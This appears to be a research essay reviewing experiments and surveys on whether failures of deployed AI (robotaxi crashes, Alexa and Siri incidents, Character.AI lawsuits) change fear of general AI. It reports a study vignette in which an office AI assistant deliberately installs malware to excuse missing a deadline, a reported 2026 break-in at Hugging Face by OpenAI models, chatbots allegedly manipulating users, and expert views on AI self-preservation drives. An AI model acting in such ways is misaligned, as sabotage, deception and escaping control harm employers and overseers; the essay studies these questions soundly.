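Their story is about an office assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and looks up and summarizes information for a department with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto the company's equipment so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers, and many of them are reprimanded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant follows procedure and downloads the software it needs, and everybody's work goes on as usual. The assistant is either a chatbot or a person, which makes four versions, and the researchers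 randomly assigned each of 720 Americans to one of them.

Participants rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure had told it not to. They also rated how likely it was to behave well, for example by saving someone in danger at some risk to itself, and how much respect and moral concern it deserved. They then answered the same questions about either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general.

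Reading about an assistant's sabotage made people think worse of assistants of the same kind, whether chatbot or human. On the seven-point scale for bad behavior, chatbot assistants in general scored 2.7 among people who had read the neutral story and 3.9 among those who had read about the sabotage. Human personal assistants scored 2.7 and 3.5. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

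In a second study, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal, a name that pilot participants had found neither very human nor very machine-like. They also had participants rate broader groups, "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The score for AIs rose from 2.5 to 3.6 after the sabotage, while the score for humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

The double standard comes from a change in the human result between the two studies. Spillover to AI was about the same size in both, 1.2 points to chatbot assistants and 1.1 points to all AIs. People don't think much less of humanity after reading that one office worker sabotaged a deadline, because they have met thousands of other humans and learn almost nothing from one more bad one. They have far less experience of AIs, so a single story can reasonably count for more.

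People who had read about a treacherous AI rated the likelihood that AIs in general would behave badly at 3.6, while people who had read about a treacherous human rated the likelihood for humans in general at 4.1. Manoli and colleagues say that people judged AIs "more harshly" than humans, but this is true only in the sense that opinions of AIs changed more.

Everyone in the second study rated both groups, so the researchers could check whether the story had made people more negative about everyone, and it had not. But they tested only one story and did not follow up with participants weeks later. They also excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a check on whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The people who remained were probably more attentive than the average person skimming the news.

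Longoni and colleagues asked about an algorithm with the same job as the one that failed, and Manoli and colleagues asked about AI as a whole. For driverless cars, the more interesting question is whether a failure in one field makes people distrust a particular system in another, such as a program that reads X-rays. Neither study asked this. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed a survey experiment on spillover between unrelated algorithms, but their abstract gives no results.

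### Who gets the blame for a crash

Researchers have studied cars mostly through questions about blame. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six stories each in which a driver's mistake in a simple or complex situation leads to a crash. The driver was always human for some participants and always a machine for the others. Participants blamed the machine more for the same mistakes and also thought it had done more to cause the crash.

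A second experiment, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, such as having to cross the center line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. The researchers thought participants might blame the machine less in these situations because they are harder for software than for people. Across human and machine drivers, participants assigned an average of about 73 points of blame out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. They still blamed the machine more overall, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

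Franklin and colleagues could not find a satisfying reason. Participants thought the machine was slightly more likely than the human to make the mistake, which counts against the explanation that people expect machines to drive better and are more disappointed when they don't. People may instead hold machines to a higher standard whatever they expect of them, as Liu and colleagues' respondents did in China and South Korea. People who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

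This last result is a reason to be careful about using blame to measure lost confidence, because a person who blames the car severely may have had high hopes for it.

Other experiments had similar results. Manoli and colleagues describe one by Hong and others, where 248 people read about accidents in which the victim survived or died. Participants consistently blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver, and the difference was larger when the accident was more severe. Liu, Du and Xu also found in 2019 that people judged crashes by self-driving cars more harshly.

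The result can reverse outside driving, and sometimes within it. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people found it more permissible for an automated vehicle to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, forgave a company more easily when an algorithm caused the harm, and were less outraged by an algorithm that discriminated than by a person who did.

The most careful of these contrary experiments appears in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Stuart and Kneer told 513 people about a potato-farming company whose fields are managed by "Jarvis". Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater, knowingly in some versions and unknowingly in others. In some versions the season is dry and many people fall ill, while in others rain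 dilutes the fertilizer and nobody is harmed.

People thought the action equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a firm, and their judgment depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. But according to Manoli and colleagues' summary, they blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm when the outcome was harmful. They were even less willing to blame the robot for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer think that when people are hurt, readers look for a human who can properly be held responsible.

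Differences between the stories may explain part of the disagreement. The robot works for a named company, Shill & Co., which readers can hold responsible instead. In Franklin and colleagues' experiments, participants could rate only the driver, so those who blamed the manufacturer could express that only through their rating of the car. No experiment has settled this, but adding a question about the manufacturer would be an easy way to test it.

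### From expected errors to fear of catastrophe

These experiments measured how likely people thought another system was to make mistakes, whether they would use it, how moral it seemed and how much blame it deserved. None measured whether participants thought AI might escape human control or cause a disaster, or how much that worried them.

The measured answers are a poor substitute for answers about catastrophe, because stories of incompetence and stories of sabotage could push those answers in opposite directions. A person who concludes from the Arkansas story that algorithms are incompetent will trust them less, but may also fear superintelligence less, as a reader might after a car fails to detect a truck. In Ezal's sabotage, an assistant deceives its employer and deliberately causes damage. This is a small-scale version of what people fear from general AI, so a rise in expected bad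 behavior is more likely to go with a rise in fear.

The closest large study with catastrophe among its outcomes used news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*.

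Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. These increases are small given that the reading was entirely about catastrophe.

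Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms looks wrong, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts.

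The experiment also contains a closer test of spillover, because the people who read about present harms rated catastrophic risks too. If failures of existing AI make people fear general AI, that group should have rated catastrophic risks higher than the control group. This comparison does not appear in the article's text, but its chart plots the third experiment's ratings for all four groups, and the data are public. The test is imperfect because the headlines covered harms such as job losses and bias, not a particular accident.

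Focus groups provide evidence about a single incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited but that many people called the incident a "warning shot", a fitting term for an event whose signal value far exceeds its damage. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes how groups of liberals and conservatives responded to messages about AI risk in July and August, using dials that they turned as they listened to show how they felt.

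The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the consultancy replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

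This is the most direct evidence that a real incident can make people take catastrophe seriously, and it is weak. Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a passage that admitted the subject sounds like science fiction. It published no figures. It was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it had an interest in finding one that worked. The break-in also resembles the feared loss of control much more closely than a car crash does.

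Participants in July supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so policy support is a poor measure of fear. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. People who used generative AI during the study did not feel more at risk from automation and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

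Campaigners disagree about which kind of message to spread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that prominent warnings about extinction have done little to raise public interest in regulating AI, and that a broad movement is more likely to form around harms people can see. Direct argument can still change people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation, where the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least, as did people who knew about self-driving cars in Othman's survey. But the audience was very unlike the public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event, and it heard an hour of argument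 about the risk itself.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives people a story about a fatal robotaxi crash, the same crash with a human driver, or no story, and then asks them about robotaxis, medical AI and AI catastrophe. One reason may be the number of participants needed. If a crash changed worry about catastrophe a quarter as much as a failed benefits algorithm changed expectations of another benefits algorithm, the effect size (d) would be about 0.09. Researchers would need around 2,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 per group, the number Longoni and colleagues aimed for in most of their studies, the chance would be about 10%.

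## Voice assistants and chatbots

Americans are far more likely to have used a chatbot or voice assistant than to have ridden in a driverless car. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, covered in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% used chatbots and 35% had a smart speaker at home, such as an Amazon Echo, while 5% had ridden in a driverless car. If everyday systems shape what people think of AI, chatbots and voice assistants have had many more opportunities to do so than driverless cars.

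Smart speakers cannot hit people as cars can, and most complaints about them concern privacy. The most serious complaints about chatbots concern people who became attached to them.

### What went wrong with Alexa and Siri

In May 2018, a story came out about a woman near Portland, Oregon, whose Amazon device had recorded a private conversation between her and her husband about hardwood floors and sent it to one of his employees. *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded* (Pullen, 2018) reports that the employee phoned and told her to unplug her Alexa devices.

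CBS News' *Amazon* reports that Amazon confirmed the incident and explained how it happened. The device mistook a word in the background for "Alexa" and woke up, then mistook more of the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud whom to send it to and heard a contact's name in the reply. It then asked for confirmation and heard "right". Four mishearings in a row are unlikely in any one home, but a company with millions of devices should expect them eventually.

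On 10 April 2019, Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had thousands of employees and contractors listen to Alexa recordings. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* summarizes the investigation. Teams in Boston, Costa Rica, India, Romania and elsewhere transcribed and annotated the recordings to help the software understand speech better. Amazon replied that the teams heard only a small sample, according to 6abc's *Thousands of Amazon employees listening to Alexa questions, report says* (2019).

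The Guardian then reported that Apple's contractors listened to Siri recordings, and users sued Apple that August. They alleged that Siri had recorded them without a "Hey, Siri" or a button press, and that Apple had shared private conversations with third parties. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million. A federal judge gave the settlement final approval on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Claimants received about $8 per device. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

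In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for "a challenge to do", and it suggested touching a coin to the live prongs of a plug. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" (Deseret News, 2021). The girl did not try it. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, Alexa had found the text on a website, and it apparently described a dangerous TikTok craze. Amazon said it had corrected the error as soon as it learned of it.

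The last major case also involved children and ended in a settlement without a trial. On 31 May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department announced that Amazon would pay a $25 million civil penalty to settle allegations that it had broken children's privacy law by keeping voice recordings and location data indefinitely and by failing to delete all of a child's data when parents asked. More than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy campaign group. According to the FTC, the settlement also requires Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and limits how it can use the data. Amazon replied that it had consulted the FTC before launching the children's service and that parents could delete recordings themselves.

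People could draw different lessons from these cases. In the Portland recording and the coin challenge, the software failed because it did not understand what it was hearing or repeating, much like a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian. The other cases concerned what companies do with data, and the devices may have been working as intended. Readers of those cases learn something about Amazon and Apple, and perhaps about the technology industry, but very little about how dangerous AI is.

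### What owners think

Many people kept buying the speakers, but ownership is a poor measure of trust. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) points to the "privacy paradox", in which people say they are seriously concerned about their privacy but do little to protect it online.

Few surveys compare owners' and non-owners' trust in voice assistants, and such comparisons would have a severe selection effect because people who dislike having a microphone at home tend not to buy one. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) surveyed 500 people who already used an assistant. Those who had developed something more like a relationship with it trusted it more and saw it as more human. The survey cannot show whether the relationship or the trust came first, because people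 may also talk more to a device they already trust.

Rebuilding the assistants on language models changes what can go wrong. In 2021 Alexa read out a passage from a website and named the site. An assistant that runs on a language model composes its own answers, so there may be no outside author to blame for a dangerous answer. Users can also become attached to it more easily because it can hold a long conversation. No published survey seems to have asked the same owners about trust before and after the switch to language models, and Pew still counts smart speakers and chatbots separately.

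People's views of chatbots are therefore the best available guide. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, and found that the uses of assistants and companions overlap. According to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit".

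### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using the app. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which now employs the founders.

The suit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and had withdrawn from his family. It also alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before he died (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families then sued Character.AI, and the parents of another boy,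 Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public at the time. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to these deaths and crises. In response to the allegations, California passed laws to make chatbots safer, and Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

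The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy does not show that the public had rejected companion chatbots. The app still had more than 20 million monthly users when the company filed, and Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also reports significant revenue problems.

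The public is worried about the kind of harm the families alleged. The Collective Intelligence Project found that nearly nine in ten people worry about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI, but more than 80% agreed that AI companions are valuable educational tools for children. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of US adults in a May 2026 Elon University survey expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Neither survey can show how much of these worries comes from the lawsuits. Parents had similar worries about television and social media, and measuring what the Garcia case added would require a poll from just before it.

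### How a voice suggests a mind

Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people apply social habits to computers that give them human cues. In a 1997 experiment, Nass and others gave computers male or female synthetic voices, and participants attributed stereotypically male or female traits and expertise to the machines, without having to believe that the computer was a man or a woman. Listeners automatically treat the source of a voice as a person, then try to work out what that person means or wants.

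*Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites this experiment and several later ones, and concludes that synthetic speech gives people a stronger impression of a person than text does, even when they know the speaker is artificial. It also describes a 2025 study by Voorveld and others in which spoken replies from a machine were more persuasive than the same replies in writing.

*How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) varied an assistant's voice and how useful its contributions were. Helpfulness significantly affected how trustworthy people found the assistant, but voice did not. A machine can seem human without a voice. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an experiment with 1,256 people, varied whether an AI adviser had a human photo, a human name and a human style of writing. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, though the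 eight designs together explained only 1.6% of the variation.

The best evidence on fear comes from experiments about a fictional assistant. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In the first experiment (254 people), some read that Corion acts independently. It switches itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Others read that it cannot turn itself on. In the second (256 people), Corion either had feelings, such as pleasure at the cool air, or had none.

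Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Average agreement was about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when Corion was independent (d = 0.28), and also when it had feelings (d = 0.32). Across all four experiments, autonomy raised the sense of threat more than feelings did, and the effect of feelings was inconsistent.

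The effect spilled over from one assistant to AI in general, even though Corion had done nothing wrong. In the office-sabotage experiment by Manoli and colleagues, people thought worse of AIs after one misbehaved, but here the idea that an assistant has a will of its own was enough to make AI seem more dangerous.

Readers in the second experiment also took feelings as a sign of intentions. Those who read about a Corion with feelings rated its ability to set its own goals and control itself about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read about one without feelings, even though their story never mentioned independence. A voice that sounds happy or hurt could therefore plausibly lead people to think that the machine wants something, and so to find AI more threatening.

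An ordinary voice would probably have a tiny effect on the sense of threat. The story about feelings raised Corion's perceived sentience by 63 points out of 100 and had an effect of 0.32 on the sense of threat. If a pleasant voice raised perceived sentience by five points, and the sense of threat rose in proportion, the effect would be about 0.025. Researchers would need around 25,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

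People also don't see much of a mind in the voice assistants and chatbots they know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human, after seeing a picture and two sentences about each. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They thought a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, was better able to plan and control itself than Alexa, Siri or ChatGPT. The Tesla also scored highest of the AIs on moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person with how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. It averaged 54.6 out of 100, close to a chimpanzee, while a Roomba vacuum cleaner averaged 23.2.

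Nobody in that study heard Alexa speak or rode in the Tesla, so the ratings reflect reputation more than experience. The moral questions also suit a car better than a smart speaker, because it is easier to picture a car hurting someone. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that speech is what makes a machine seem to have intentions, since moving through the world and making decisions there seems to do so at least as well.

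### Whether chatbot users worry more about AI

The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit, has asked nationally representative samples about AI in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. Between late 2021 and spring 2023, the share of adults who thought AI may harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and other polls from the time also show rising worry.

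A national rise in worry does not show that worry rose among users. AIMS also asked a separate sample in 2023 to rate the mental abilities of large language models. On a 100-point scale, language models averaged 58 for thinking analytically and 32 for having feelings, compared with 67 and 37 for AI in general. So the public in 2023 thought the technology behind ChatGPT had less of a mind than AI in general, which people apparently imagined as more impressive.

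Pew's figures cover a longer period. They show many more people using ChatGPT and almost no change in concern:

| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% |

If starting to use ChatGPT made a person 20 percentage points more likely to be mainly concerned, the 26-point growth in the share of users should have raised overall concern by about five points, but concern did not rise. If using ChatGPT reassured people by the same amount, concern should have fallen by about five points. Something else could have canceled out either effect, but the simplest explanation is that using a chatbot has little effect on the average person's concern.

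Groups that use AI more seem to worry more. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society. Pew found that 48% of those under 30 hold this view, compared with 37% of those over 50, and young adults are also much more likely to use ChatGPT. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, wealthy ones with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

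Neither pattern shows that users worry more than non-users. Suppose 70% of adults under 30 use chatbots, and 45% of those users and 55% of the non-users expect AI to harm society. Then 48% of the whole age group expects harm. Suppose also that 35% of adults over 50 use chatbots, and 31% of those users and 40% of the non-users expect harm. Then the figure for that group is 37%. Both totals match Pew's. The younger group uses chatbots more and worries more, but within each group users worry less than non-users.

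Even a direct comparison of individual users and non-users could mislead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that half of US adults never use a chatbot and that most of them don't feel they are missing out. Some non-users presumably stay away because they dislike AI, which would make users look calmer even if chatbots reassured nobody. Other people may use chatbots because they are worried, for example about falling behind at work. Among daily users, Gallup found that those who use AI once a day felt very differently about it from those who use it several times a day, so a poll with a single "daily" category could hide the difference.

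In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using generative AI did not make British adults feel more at risk from automation. But the participants used it for one session, while the families in the Character.AI cases alleged harms that built up over months.

Regular users do report problems of that slower kind. In Elon's survey, 39% of people who used language models said they were growing too dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Most also described their experience as positive overall. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 31% of 1,000 surveyed people who use AI for social or emotional purposes considered their chatbot a friend. Someone can depend on a chatbot, enjoy it and be uneasy about it at the same time, but a question about whether they are more excited or more concerned reduces all of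 that to one answer.

### Which failures resemble the fear of general AI

If the families' account of Character.AI is right, its chatbots were dangerous because they were very good at keeping a teenager talking, whereas a driverless car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its job. Harm from a system that does its task well is much closer to the usual fear about general AI. The chatbot case also involves persuasion, which a system without a body would need to escape human control.

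Smart speakers have less to do with that fear than cars do. The Portland recording was a comic version of a sensor failure, and the arguments over recordings were about company policy. But those arguments may matter to people who worry about AI companies, since a firm that did not disclose that its staff listened to customers at home might also fail to disclose a more dangerous problem.

The order is less clear if people react more to what a machine seems to be than to how it fails. Pauketat and colleagues found that a machine's autonomy alarms people more reliably than its feelings do, and Ladak and colleagues' participants saw more autonomy in a Tesla than in ChatGPT. That study predates the wide use of chatbots as agents that carry out tasks on their own, and Corion's independence describes those agents better than it describes a chatbot that waits for the next question. As people get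 used to software that books, buys and writes to others for them, they may come to see the talking systems as the more autonomous ones.

People may also draw a narrow conclusion from the chatbot cases. Parents who read about Sewell Setzer can respond by keeping their children off companion apps, and most of the rules that followed his death were similar restrictions. Adults who have felt manipulated by a chatbot have a more direct reason to wonder what a stronger system could do to them. However, the 22% in Elon's survey could range from people who noticed some flattery to people who believe a chatbot deceived them.

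## What AI experts infer from deployed systems

AI researchers know better than most people how a driverless car differs from a chatbot, so they should be better at judging which failures bear on general AI. Several surveys have measured how worried they are, but the published results of the largest ones include no question about which evidence shaped the answers. We therefore have to infer the influence of deployed systems from indirect clues and from the few experts who have publicly argued about that influence.

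### What experts told the surveyors

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy, et al., 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. Pew drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, and about 13% of the 7,933 it emailed responded.

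The experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce jobs for truck drivers (62% versus 33%), presumably with self-driving trucks in mind. They were less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general (39% versus 64%).

The public's answer is strange, because about 85% of the Pew panel members in Wali's study expected driverless cars to lead to job losses. Some of the difference may come from wording, since Wali did not ask about a specific occupation, and some from the many Pew respondents who were unsure. But the simplest explanation is that many people don't picture a self-driving truck when a pollster mentions artificial intelligence. That would also help explain why crashes have so little visible effect on polls about AI.

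Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) includes a question on whether AI today would drive someone from one place to another better or worse than a professional driver, but none on how respondents came to their views.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked more directly about catastrophe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. Each person got one of three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% for two of the questions and 10% for the third, which asked about people failing to control advanced AI. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

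These estimates are uncertain. AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and in a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. But the 5% median doesn't seem to come from worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, notes that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines gave the same median. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the *FAQ* describes those results as coming soon.

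The group asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its surveys allow the same kind of timing test as YouGov's British polls. Between the first two surveys, companies missed their deadlines for driverless cars and Elaine Herzberg died. Yet the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and the estimate moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

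The median could miss a real shift from 4% to 6% because people tend to give round numbers. Progress elsewhere in AI may also have offset the discouraging news about cars. Still, if researchers had treated cars as a guide to AI as a whole, their forecasts should have moved noticeably later by 2022.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking for reasons. "P(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

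The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. They tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Those in the other expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But the clusters overlapped. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

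Field suspects that many skeptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Those who knew it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation (−0.23) accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and it may be that worried people are more likely to read the literature. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed respondents' views. The averages for safety researchers, by far the most worried group, seem to come from only seven people.

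Field interprets the most concerned respondents as worrying about future superintelligence rather than failures of existing machine learning, though the survey did not ask them about this. The only published comment about driving came from someone in the other camp, who thought neural networks could never produce general AI and gave a neural model directly controlling a vehicle as an example of AI used in the wrong place. This respondent, like a reader who hears that a Tesla missed a truck, sees the weakness of neural networks as making cars more dangerous and superintelligence less plausible.

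Two newer projects do collect experts' reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts rate something, read one another's anonymous reasons and then rate it again. In late 2025, its 272 experts estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Catastrophe meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which includes far more than extinction.

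The five risks the experts judged most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Except perhaps for false information, none of these is mainly about a system performing its task badly, which is the usual complaint when a self-driving car hits someone.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the other project, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. The project aims to find out why experts believe what they do (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Because the panel is designed to run for three years, researchers could survey the same experts before and after a major accident.

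### Lessons that experts draw from cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, has drawn detailed lessons about AI from driverless cars. She urged the US Senate to regulate AI in vehicles a few weeks before Joshua Brown's death, and later advised NHTSA on safety. Her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT, since both make statistical guesses from past data without understanding the situation they are in.

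Her first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes are harder to find. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the laser sensor's correct reading. Such failures are hard to predict because nobody can list all the possible cases in advance. AI researchers mostly agree with her about this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 69% thought it likely or very likely that leading AI systems in 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people.

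The best reply is that moving errors from drivers to programmers can still be worth it, a possibility to which Cummings's article gives little weight. A coding mistake affects the whole fleet, but so does the fix, while every new human driver has to learn from scratch. Waymo's injury record in its established cities is much better than that of human drivers. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars were in rear-end collisions about twice as often as human-driven ones, but Teoh and colleagues later found the opposite for Waymo's cars. She also saw opinion in San Francisco turning against the cars, but support there rose sharply over the next two years. She was writing when Cruise was still on the road, though, and much of her evidence concerned Cruise and driver assistance.

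Cummings expected language models to struggle, as self-driving cars do, whenever the world did not match their training data. Models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, so her view has not held up as a limit on what AI can achieve. It is still sound as a warning about reliability, because a system that can do extraordinary things may still fail at easy ones.

She concluded that governments should oversee AI much more closely, but she opposed a ban or even a pause. She also dismissed "Chicken Littles" who thought machines could already outsmart people. Deployed narrow systems made her worry more about such systems but not about general AI.

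In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars fit this pattern, since companies tested them for years before opening driverless services.

Industry forecasts suggest the same. World Economic Forum (2025) concluded that robotaxis had proved technically feasible, but the costs of software, infrastructure and expansion were holding them back. It expected large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities by 2035. McKinsey's survey of industry leaders, *Where to next?*, reports that expected adoption dates have continued to move later. Both sources stress cost, so safety may be only part of the reason for the delay, although some of that cost comes from making the software safe.

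In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

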